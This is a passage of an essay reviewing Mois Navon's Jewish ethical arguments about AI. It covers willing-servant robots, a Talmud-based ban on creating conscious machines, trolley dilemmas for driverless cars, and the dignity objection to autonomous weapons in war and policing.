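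The argument from duty is much better, partly because it can deal with the non-identity problem. If making someone to be used is disrespectful, it may be wrong even when that person is glad to exist. Navon also, less convincingly, compares the servant to a child whose parents knowingly bring it into a life of suffering. The Talmud forbids a man to marry into a family with epilepsy or leprosy, and in 1980 a California court let a child with a genetic impairment sue over "wrongful life". But those cases concern serious illness, whereas the laundry robot is healthy and happy. Navon admits that the comparison may seem exaggerated, and it works only if he has already shown that a life without autonomy is hardly worth living.

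Much therefore depends on how free the robot is, and Navon and Petersen have slightly different robots in mind. Navon defines an artificial servant as one "without the capacity to break free of this fate", whereas Petersen's robot can quit. Navon also accepts, following Maimonides, that human beings are born with dispositions they must learn to master, and a robot that could master its love of laundry would have the same task.

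The freedom Petersen describes is rather limited, however. He says the robots would find it at least as hard to give up laundry as we would to give up food or sex, so their manufacturer could be confident that hardly any would leave. Navon's objection still applies to that manufacturer, who has chosen another person's deepest desire for the convenience of customers. The objection doesn't depend on Maimonides either. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) also argues that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy.

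### The golem that asked to be unmade

None of this rules out making a conscious machine and leaving it free. Such machines might be children for the infertile or friends for the lonely. But people might discriminate against them, or the machines might compete with us or escape our control. In *"Let Us Make Man in Our Image"* (2023), also a chapter of the thesis, Navon says that nobody can settle the matter by predicting consequences. He looks instead for a duty, which he finds in the literature on golems.

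Navon draws on the historian Moshe Idel to distinguish three kinds of golem. The simplest can move but experiences nothing, like a mindless machine. The most common kind has an animal soul, so it feels but cannot speak. The third has a human soul, and Navon finds only one example in the tradition.

That golem appears in a mystical story that may date from the ninth century. The prophet Jeremiah and his son Ben Sira study the *Book of Creation*, a work on how God made the world by combining letters. After three years they produce a man with the words "The Lord God is True" on his forehead. The man uses a knife to scrape off the first letter of *emet*, "true", which leaves *met*, "dead". Jeremiah is horrified and asks why. The golem answers with a parable about an architect whom the people made king for his skill, then left for others who had learned his art. He explains that if humans can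 make a man, they will abandon God. He tells his makers to reverse the letters, and he turns to dust. In another version Jeremiah concludes that people should study these matters to understand God's power but not put them into practice.

Navon declines to use the golem story as law, though it seems to support his position. The golem worries that people will lose their faith, and Navon observes that many already have. Bleich likewise finds no legal prohibition in the story. The text also comes from outside the Talmud, which limits its authority.

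Navon also considers the biblical ban on crossbreeding species. Nachmanides explained that whoever mixes species acts as if God had left creation unfinished. Steinberg and Loike answer that this ban is a divine decree without a stated reason, so nobody should extend it to new cases. Jewish thought also generally encourages people to improve the world, on the basis of God's command to Adam and Eve to master the earth.

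### Rava's man

The text Navon does treat as law is in the Talmud, at Sanhedrin 65b. Rava says the righteous could create a world if they wished, and cites Isaiah's words that sins separate people from God. He then creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him and gets no answer. Rabbi Zeira says, "You are from my pietist friends. Return to your dust." In the same passage, two other rabbis, Hanina and Oshaia, study the *Book of Creation* every Sabbath eve, make a calf and eat it.

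Navon reads the first part as an experiment. Rava hypothesizes that someone without sin could create as God does, and he makes the man to test this. The experiment fails because the man cannot speak and so has only an animal soul. Some commentators blamed Rava's sins. Judah Loew of Prague, whom later legend credited with creating the most famous golem, thought the task impossible for anyone, since even God cannot make another being like Himself. Navon adds that, according to Ecclesiastes, nobody is free of sin. He concludes that the Talmud included the story to end the idea that humans could make a human mind.

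Navon derives a prohibition from Rabbi Zeira's response to the failed experiment. Under the principle of *maaseh rav*, "the act of a rabbi", the Talmud recounts what rabbis did so that people can learn the law from it. Rabbi Zeira destroyed the man, and Navon infers that nobody should have made him. He says this holds even if the event never happened. Since the man had only an animal soul, the ban covers any *sentient* being in human form, including one that cannot reflect on its own thoughts.

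The Talmud calls the creation of the calf "categorically permissible", and several interpreters, including Bleich, take this as permission to make a man too. Navon concludes the opposite, because the two stories appear together in the Talmud but the approval, a few pages later, mentions only the calf. He thinks it would have mentioned the man as well if making him had been allowed.

A simpler explanation for that silence is that the sage Abaye needed only one example of allowed magic, and he used the calf. In the later passage he sorts magic into three kinds: punishable by death, forbidden but unpunished, and allowed. If he approved of the calf because the rabbis made it with the *Book of Creation* rather than sorcery, his approval would also cover a man made the same way.

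### One act or two?

A more serious problem with Navon's use of *maaseh rav* is that Rava was also a rabbi, and one of the greatest legal authorities in the Talmud. If we can learn the law from a rabbi's act, then we can learn from Rava's that one may make a man. Navon therefore has to show that the story favours Rabbi Zeira. His evidence is that Rabbi Zeira acts last and that Rava does not bring the man back to life, although in another Talmudic story Rava revives Rabbi Zeira after killing him at a feast. But the standard text of that story names Rabbah, an earlier sage, instead of Rava. Copyists often confused the two names, so the discrepancy is not decisive, but it makes the story a weak basis for a prohibition.

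Rabbi Zeira also never says that Rava did wrong. The most direct lesson of Rabbi Zeira's act is that one may destroy an artificial man who cannot speak, and Tzvi Ashkenazi used it this way when he asked whether a golem could count among the ten men needed for communal prayer. He mentioned a report that his ancestor, Elijah of Chelm, had made a golem, and he did not condemn making one.

Many mystics took Rava's failure as a reason to become holier and try again. Even Abraham Isaac Kook, the first chief rabbi of pre-state Israel, used Rava's saying to describe what humanity could achieve by joining its growing powers to pure ethics. Navon quotes Kook at length, then argues that the ethical achievement here would be to refrain from building conscious machines.

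Navon concedes that interpreting a story is more art than science. His interpretation is possible, and it makes good sense of Rabbi Zeira's abruptness. But he needs the story to create a binding prohibition that earlier authorities didn't find in it, and the story is too ambiguous to do that. Bleich, as Navon reports his position, finds neither a ban nor encouragement in the story, which seems closer to the text.

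### What the ban would cover

If the Talmud allows making a calf that can feel but forbids making a man who can feel, the rule depends on human form. This is awkward for anyone worried about today's AI. Unlike Rava's man, a chatbot can speak but has no human body, so one that could suffer might seem closer to the calf, and therefore permitted.

Navon could include a sentient chatbot in his ban in two ways. He could count it as humanlike because of how people respond to it, as he does when he extends his rule of courtesy to chatbots. But this stretches "human form" from a body to a manner of speaking, which the story does not support. His better argument is that he also wants to ban any machine with second-order consciousness, whatever it is made of. He thinks a computer that gained bare sentience would be able to reflect almost at once, so a sentient chatbot would soon come under this second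 ban. The story is less help here, however, because nobody in it makes such a being. If Rava's man *had* answered, Rabbi Zeira could not have killed him. Navon guesses that Rabbi Zeira would have scolded Rava instead.

Navon thinks humans cannot give a creature a human soul but might be able to make one that feels, and his ban covers both. In AI and Faith's *A Review of Making Man in Our Image, A Jewish Perspective*, the sociologist William Barylo summarises the argument less carefully, as if the impossibility were the reason for the ban. In his summary, only the sinless could create, nobody is sinless, and so nobody should try. That doesn't follow, since there is little point in forbidding what nobody can do.

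Navon also wants to forbid attempts to build a conscious machine, because nobody today has a reliable test for whether an attempt has succeeded. This applies his rule of strictness in doubt before the machine exists. The precaution is sensible for someone who may be wrong about silicon, and it applies even more clearly to living material, such as the lab-grown nerve cells on which some researchers are trying to run robots. Navon argues that the golem was biological too, so these experiments are closer to Rava's creation of a golem than chatbot development is.

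### Is anyone trying?

According to Divrei Navon's *From i-Robot to my-Robot*, conscious humanoid robots are the AI industry's "openly stated goal". Some researchers do want this. Navon quotes Hod Lipson, who runs a robotics laboratory at Columbia University, as saying that a machine with human-level consciousness would "eclipse everything else we've done". Navon also says that seventy-two other laboratories are pursuing consciousness, but the survey he cites counted projects on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human tasks. In his notes, he writes that experts disagree about whether such AI would need to be conscious, and that John McCarthy, a founder of AI, wanted robots to be appliances rather than people. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines its goal as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and does not mention consciousness.

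So the claim is false of the industry as a whole. Rava set out to make a man, but a company might make a conscious system by accident while trying to build one that writes better code, and a ban on attempting consciousness would not obviously prevent that. Jewish law often permits an act when its forbidden result is neither intended nor certain. To cover such accidents, Navon would have to forbid some research that has other aims, and he does not say which.

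### A law for everyone?

Navon wants the ban to bind all of humanity. He argues that the question concerns everyone and that nothing in Rabbi Zeira's act is specifically Jewish. He adds that the Torah was meant for all peoples, since the rabbis taught that God commanded the Israelites to write it in seventy languages. The Talmud applies the Torah's values, so it should matter to everyone too.

Klimowicz's objection that Navon's religious grounds cannot bind outsiders applies most directly here. Secular people may share some biblical values, she says, but they justify them in other ways, for example by reason. She allows that the story might persuade non-Jews who take a dark view of human nature, but they are far from everyone. Her point is hard to answer, and Navon's argument also faces a problem within Judaism. Rabbinic tradition already has seven laws for all humanity, which forbid murder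 and theft but not making artificial people. A rabbi who wanted to bind non-Jews would normally start from those laws.

Klimowicz also says that the ban looks more like a judgement about bad results than a duty. This is only partly fair, because Navon derives the ban from a rabbi's authority, and a believer could obey it without knowing its purpose. But when Navon explains to other people why they should accept it, he cites the computer scientist Bill Joy's fear that such technologies could wipe out humanity. That is an argument from consequences, and Navon had said that such arguments could not settle the question.

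Her last complaint is that Navon offers no way to put the ban into practice. He acknowledges that many think enforcement would be difficult or impossible, and he quotes Bleich's lament that "that which can be done will be done". His own view of consciousness makes the problem worse, because if no test can show whether a machine is conscious, an inspector could not tell whether a laboratory had built a conscious one. The inspector would have to ask what the laboratory was trying to do, and most laboratories could truthfully answer that they were only trying to make their machines more useful.

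## Machines that decide over life and death: driverless cars, weapons and policing

Navon has written three papers on machines that might kill people without having a mind: driverless cars, military weapons and police weapons. He is far more permissive about these than about conscious machines, because he thinks people answer for what they do, whatever tool they use. In *A Jewish Theological Perspective on Technology (Orthodox)*, he points out that Genesis does not say how Cain killed Abel, and concludes that the method made no difference to Cain's guilt. Later rabbis suggested a stone, a stick or a knife. Navon takes their interest in the weapon to show that tools are nonetheless not neutral, since they make new acts possible.

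### A crash the car cannot avoid

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander must decide whether to switch it to another track, where it will kill one. Navon took up this problem in *The Trolley Problem Just Got Digital*, which he circulated in 2018 and published in the journal BDD in 2026.

Suppose the brakes of a driverless car fail as it approaches five people crossing the road. If it goes straight on, it will kill all five. It could instead swerve onto the pavement and kill one bystander, or into a wall and kill its only passenger.

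Mosaic's *Finding an Answer in Jewish Law to the Ethical Problem* (2020) summarises an essay on driverless cars by Shmuel Reichman, which begins with a case in the Talmud. A man tells the sage Rabbah that the ruler of his city has ordered him to kill someone or die. Rabbah replies that he must accept death, because nobody can say that his blood is redder than the other man's. So a passenger may not save himself by sending the car into a bystander. It is less clear whether the principle also forbids sending the car into one bystander to save five people. Perhaps nobody can rank lives, however many are on each side, or perhaps five lives do outweigh one.

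The Jerusalem Talmud, the version compiled in the land of Israel, has a case closer to the trolley problem. Attackers surround a group of travellers and threaten to kill them all unless they hand one over. The travellers must all die rather than choose someone. They may surrender a man whom the attackers have named, though Maimonides adds that he must also deserve death. Nobody has named the bystander on the pavement, so by this rule the car may not choose him. The ruling is very strict, since it forbids choosing even a traveller who would have died anyway, whereas the bystander is in no danger until the car turns.

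The best-known argument for swerving comes from Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz (d. 1953), known to Orthodox Jews as the Hazon Ish. He imagined an arrow flying towards a crowd and a man who could deflect it so that it killed one person elsewhere. He suggested that deflecting the arrow is essentially an act of rescue, even though somebody dies, whereas handing over a traveller is cruel in itself. Swerving a car away from five people might be like deflecting the arrow. But the Hazon Ish left the question open, and Eliezer Waldenberg, a rabbinic judge in Jerusalem, later ruled that the man should do nothing.

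### Navon's answer

In February 2020, Navon took students at Yeshiva University through Jewish texts on dilemmas like the trolley problem and concluded that the texts gave no clear-cut guidance, according to YU News' *Mois Navon, Self-Driving Cars and the Trolley Problem* (2020). The commentators had in mind a person who must decide on the spot whether to kill people he can see, whereas a programmer writes code years before it reaches the road, for a case that may never arise. Navon said that driverless cars exist to save lives, so the car should "save the many at the expense of the individual".

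The car in the example must therefore spare the five. Counting lives does not settle whether it should hit the bystander or the wall, since one person dies either way. Rabbah's principle could settle that, because the passenger may not save his own life by killing the bystander. In another Talmudic case, two men are crossing a desert and one has just enough water to save himself. Rabbi Akiva rules that he may drink it, because his own life comes first. This seems to favour the passenger, but the man in the desert only keeps his own water, while the passenger would be saved by the car hitting someone else.

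A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total results, would also spare the five. But he would give a human driver the same advice, and he might count years of life, so that one child could outweigh two pensioners. Navon counts people and applies his rule only to the programmed car. He also reasons differently, arguing that the programmer is trying to raise everyone's statistical odds of survival. This argument is attractive because the people at risk would all choose a rule of swerving if they did not yet know where they would be standing. With five people in the car's path and one bystander, each of the six would have a five in six chance of dying if the car went straight on, but a one in six chance if it swerved into the bystander.

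But the same reasoning supports practices that Jewish law plainly forbids. In 1975 the philosopher John Harris imagined a lottery that picks healthy people at random and gives each one's organs to several dying patients. This too would improve everybody's odds of survival. Navon needs a reason why the car may kill a bystander when the surgeon may not. The Hazon Ish offers one, because the car diverts an existing danger while the surgeon creates a new one. The old sources are therefore more useful to Navon than he suggests. His calculation also assumes that people share the risks evenly, but some will walk beside driverless cars all their lives and never ride in one.

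### Who writes the rule and who is to blame

Navon listed five groups that might decide how the car should behave: programmers, technology suppliers, carmakers, owners and the government. He thought only the government could be impartial. He said Mobileye would not make the choice: "We'll program for the customers; we're not moral ethicists but computer scientists."

There is good reason not to leave the decision to buyers. Klampfer (2022), in *Ethical and Political Dilemmas of Programming Autonomous Vehicles*, cites research in which people wanted others to ride in cars that minimise total harm but preferred to ride in cars that put their passengers first. He argues that the state can solve this problem by limiting consumer choice. Carmakers are also tempted to favour passengers. The Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard recounts that a Mercedes-Benz manager reportedly promised to do so, but the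 company then said that the press had misquoted him and that it had no right to weigh human lives.

On his website, Mikyab, Rabbi Michael Abraham suggests that a regulator could approve several sets of values for driverless cars and let each passenger pick one. He expects that even with this choice, the cars would kill fewer people than human drivers do now. The scheme would respect passengers' consciences, but they could still choose to shift danger onto pedestrians unless the regulator ruled that out.

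In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving banned choosing between victims by age or sex and offsetting one victim against another, but it allowed general programming that reduces the number of injuries. This is close to Navon's distinction between a programmer and a driver. The distinction is a fine one, because a rule that reduces the number of injuries will sometimes direct a car at one person instead of five.

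Choosing the rule in advance doesn't remove responsibility for the deaths. In a lesson on Mikyab, Abraham connects the programmer's position with indirect causation. Jewish courts usually cannot punish someone who causes harm indirectly, but he is not innocent. Maimonides says that a man who hires a killer, or ties someone up and leaves him for a lion, is guilty of murder before God even though no human court may execute him. So Navon cannot rely on the two years between writing the code and the crash. His better point is that the programmer does not know who will die and has singled nobody out. A government that writes the rule takes on some of the responsibility, but if the principle Navon draws from Cain is right, the engineers who carry it out keep their share.

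### How often it will happen

Many people who study driverless cars think trolley cases are a distraction. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that anyone who understands the mathematics behind these vehicles will find other design choices far more important. A car makes a long series of small decisions from uncertain estimates of where things are and what they will do next, and it never faces a single choice between two certain deaths. Noah Goodall's *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) proposes treating the ethics of driving as the management of risk, which a car must do on every journey. For example, a car that gives a cyclist more room moves closer to oncoming traffic, and its designers must decide how much danger to shift from one to the other.

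Navon largely agrees that these dilemmas are rare. He told the students that driverless cars would meet far fewer of them than human drivers do, and that the evening's discussion was "more of an academic exercise than applied technology". Divrei Navon's *Autonomous Vehicle Ethics* uses more dramatic language, calling the problem "very real" and the programming of life-and-death decisions a "burning question".

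There are two decent arguments for still discussing the trolley problem. *Driving on autopilot*, from Science in the Classroom, argues that a car will do something in an unavoidable crash, so its makers need a rule even if it is never used. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that invented cases help to identify which principles should govern ordinary risks. Navon's aim of improving everyone's odds suits the cyclist case better than the trolley case, but it needs a further rule about how to divide the danger. If a cyclist with a helmet is less likely to die when hit than one without, a car that only minimises deaths will steer towards the cyclist who took more care.

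Engineering can sometimes remove the dilemma. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) quotes the company Nuro, whose delivery vehicles carry no people and can therefore be sacrificed, along with their contents, in a crash.

The choice of rule for rare cases matters much less than how safe the cars are overall. Navon cited a World Health Organization figure of 1.25 million road deaths a year and insurers' estimates that driverless cars could prevent 90% of deaths and injuries. If that forecast were right, worldwide adoption would save about 3,000 lives a day. It may well be too optimistic, since software makes mistakes that people do not. But even a much smaller reduction would save more people than the best possible answer to the trolley problem.

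### Death by machine and human dignity

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Opponents often say that these weapons violate human dignity. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018), published on its law blog, quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who wants a ban to preserve "human morality, dignity, justice, and law". Asaro holds that a killing can be legitimate only if someone who can understand the value of a human life has considered whether this one must end. A machine can match a figure to a target profile, but it cannot understand the value of the life it is ending.

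Robert Sparrow adds that even enemies owe each other a minimum of respect. Following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he holds that a soldier must relate to the man he attacks as another person. Sparrow thinks this relationship disappears when an army sends a robot to choose its victims.

The dignity objection would apply even to a weapon that never hit a civilian, which is why *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends dignity as the main argument for a ban. Better technology might one day solve the problem of telling civilians from soldiers, and an argument about civilian deaths also implies that killing soldiers with these weapons is acceptable. If Navon can refute the dignity objection, campaigners lose the argument that better technology could not answer.

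### Navon's reply

Navon replied to the objection in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Battlefield Dignity* (2023). Divrei Navon's *Parshat Shoftim* gives his conclusion that it is a "category error". In his view, war with fully autonomous weapons affects dignity no more than war with sticks and stones, guns or cruise missiles.

Kutz (2024) explains Navon's two kinds of dignity in *Der Tragödie erster Teil* ("The Tragedy, Part One"), a review of the book in which the chapter appeared. Navon draws on the Bible and its rabbinic interpreters to distinguish dignity on the battlefield, which consists of courage and self-sacrifice, from dignity off the battlefield, which lies in relationships between people. On this view, critics who demand that a weapon recognise its victim as a person apply the second kind where it does not belong. Navon even suggests that replacing soldiers with machines could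 advance human dignity.

The chapter deals only with dignity, so it does not give general permission to use autonomous weapons. An army would still have to show that its weapons can distinguish a soldier from a farmer, and under Navon's principle about tools, the people who deploy the weapons remain answerable for the result.

He is right that soldiers have rarely given the people they kill the individual attention Asaro asks for. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't consider each man in it, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. Koch (2024), in *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics*, adds that imprecise weapons have left many soldiers to die slowly and in degrading conditions, and asks whether more precise weapons might be an improvement. Someone who accepts artillery but rejects a more accurate robot has to explain why the robot is worse for the man it hits.

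However, Navon's own account of battlefield dignity does not address Asaro and Sparrow's concern, which is about the person who dies. Navon bases dignity on the courage and self-sacrifice of the person fighting, but a conscript asleep in a barracks or a civilian near the target is not showing courage. The account also makes it hard to see how robots could be progress. If soldiers gain dignity by risking their lives, an army that sends machines instead takes that chance away. Using machines might spare soldiers the horrors of war, which is an excellent reason to use them, but not one based on this account of dignity.

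The list of weapons that runs from sticks to robots also has a problem. *Crimes of Dispassion* places autonomous weapons in a long history of systematic killing, but argues that they differ from earlier methods in ways that make such killing easier. A commander who wants to shoot a thousand people with rifles needs soldiers willing to do it, and some may refuse. With autonomous weapons he may need only a few technicians. Navon's observation that tools make new acts possible is therefore a reason not to treat every weapon alike.

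Human soldiers sometimes spare enemies whom they could lawfully kill. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the philosopher Michael Walzer collected accounts of men who had an enemy in their sights but could not bring themselves to shoot because he was bathing or holding up his trousers, whereas a weapon that followed the law perfectly would shoot him. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) oppose autonomous weapons even if they prove better than people at keeping the rules of war. The soldiers' restraint shows that taking people out of the decision can remove something valuable, although missiles and mines had already removed much of it. It doesn't show that every death by machine is an indignity.

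*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* offers the sensible middle position that a weapon respects dignity if it acts as a responsible combatant would. This standard would allow some autonomous weapons and forbid others. It is also more demanding than Navon's argument, since a responsible combatant knows when not to fire.

### From the battlefield to the street

Navon says that in ordinary life, where police work takes place, dignity lies in relationships between people. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems for Policing*, Navon (2025) therefore concedes much more to his opponents. He accepts that a machine cannot recognise a person's worth, and that letting it kill people treats them as objects. But he argues from Jewish legal sources that social harmony and the preservation of life matter more than dignity, and concludes that the indignities such weapons may cause need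 not stop police or armies from using them.

The two papers reach the same practical conclusion for somewhat different reasons. In the first, Navon argues that critics misapply the idea of dignity to war. In the second, he accepts that the idea applies but argues that other values outweigh it. These positions are compatible if he means the second argument as a fallback for armies as well. In that case the second argument is the one that matters, because it would work even if the critics were right to apply dignity to war.

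Jewish law supports Navon's ranking of life above dignity. It lets people break almost any commandment to save a life, while dignity overrides far less. But the duty to save life also limits what police may do. Under the law of the pursuer, anyone may kill a man who is chasing another to murder him, yet Maimonides condemns a rescuer who kills when wounding would have been enough. A police robot would therefore have to judge whether the suspect is about to kill and whether less than lethal force would stop him. The suspect's life counts too, and shooting early is harder to excuse when the only other risk is damage to the robot than when a frightened officer fires.

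In July 2016, a gunman in Dallas shot five police officers dead. Police killed him by sending a robot carrying explosives to where he was hiding. Navon's ranking fits this case well, since the man was still threatening lives. But the police controlled the robot remotely and decided themselves to detonate the bomb. The case supports using machines to keep officers out of danger, but it doesn't settle whether a machine should make that decision.

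Preserving social harmony is a much weaker reason to kill than saving life. A government can call almost any protest a threat to harmony, and people living under harsh governments have the most reason to fear police weapons that fire whenever ordered to. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, called the use of force by unmanned systems in policing an "affront to human dignity". Navon's argument would be safer if it relied only on immediate danger to life.

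### Other Jewish views and the international debate

Rabbi Shlomo Brody also argues from Jewish ethics but reaches the opposite conclusion about war. In *Jewish Ethics in the Age of Autonomous Warfare* (Sapir, 2023), he calls the broad use of autonomous weapons "a terrible moral mistake", even if they produced results as good as human decisions. He thinks the problem of legal responsibility can be solved, but that nothing can replace the "ethical reckoning" of a person who has to account for a decision to kill.

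Navon's reply does not answer Brody's objection, which concerns the conscience of those who kill more than the dignity of those killed. Navon should take the objection seriously, because he tells people to speak politely to mindless robots on the grounds that habits form character. Maimonides, too, taught that people acquire virtues by repeated action. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, Güneysu (2026) similarly argues that soldiers learn military virtues by practising them on the job, so an army that leaves the practice to machines may gradually lose them. Navon could answer that many soldiers come home from war brutalised, and that fewer would if machines did the fighting. Ancient texts cannot settle which effect is greater, because that depends on what happens in actual armies.

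Daniel Nevins, a rabbi in the Conservative movement, which is less traditional than Orthodoxy, considers cars, medicine and weapons together. Nevins (2019) asks whether Jews are liable for what machines do on their behalf, and whether systems that incorporate halakhic principles may make life-or-death decisions. Navon treats cars and weapons in separate papers, and comparing the two would strengthen his answers. He wants a government to set the rules for cars because the other parties have conflicts of interest. With weapons, the government has a conflict of interest too, so his reasoning suggests that someone else should set limits on it.

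Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but they have not agreed on any international law to govern them. FJMC, a federation of Jewish men's clubs, reports that the main concerns at a week of UN talks on a draft document were lack of human control, accountability, and breaches of law and ethics. According to The Jerusalem Post, each country makes its own rules in the meantime, and some require a human decision for every lethal act while others come close to requiring none. Abraham thinks a worldwide ban is naive and, like Navon, denies that these weapons are an entirely new moral category.

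Navon's argument counts against a ban that rests on dignity, but not against a treaty that requires human control so that someone remains accountable. Nicole Kunkel, a Protestant theologian who co-edited the book containing his battlefield chapter, argues there for control that goes well beyond pressing a button. Navon could accept this without changing his position on dignity. People can fairly be held accountable for what their weapons do only if they have enough control over them.
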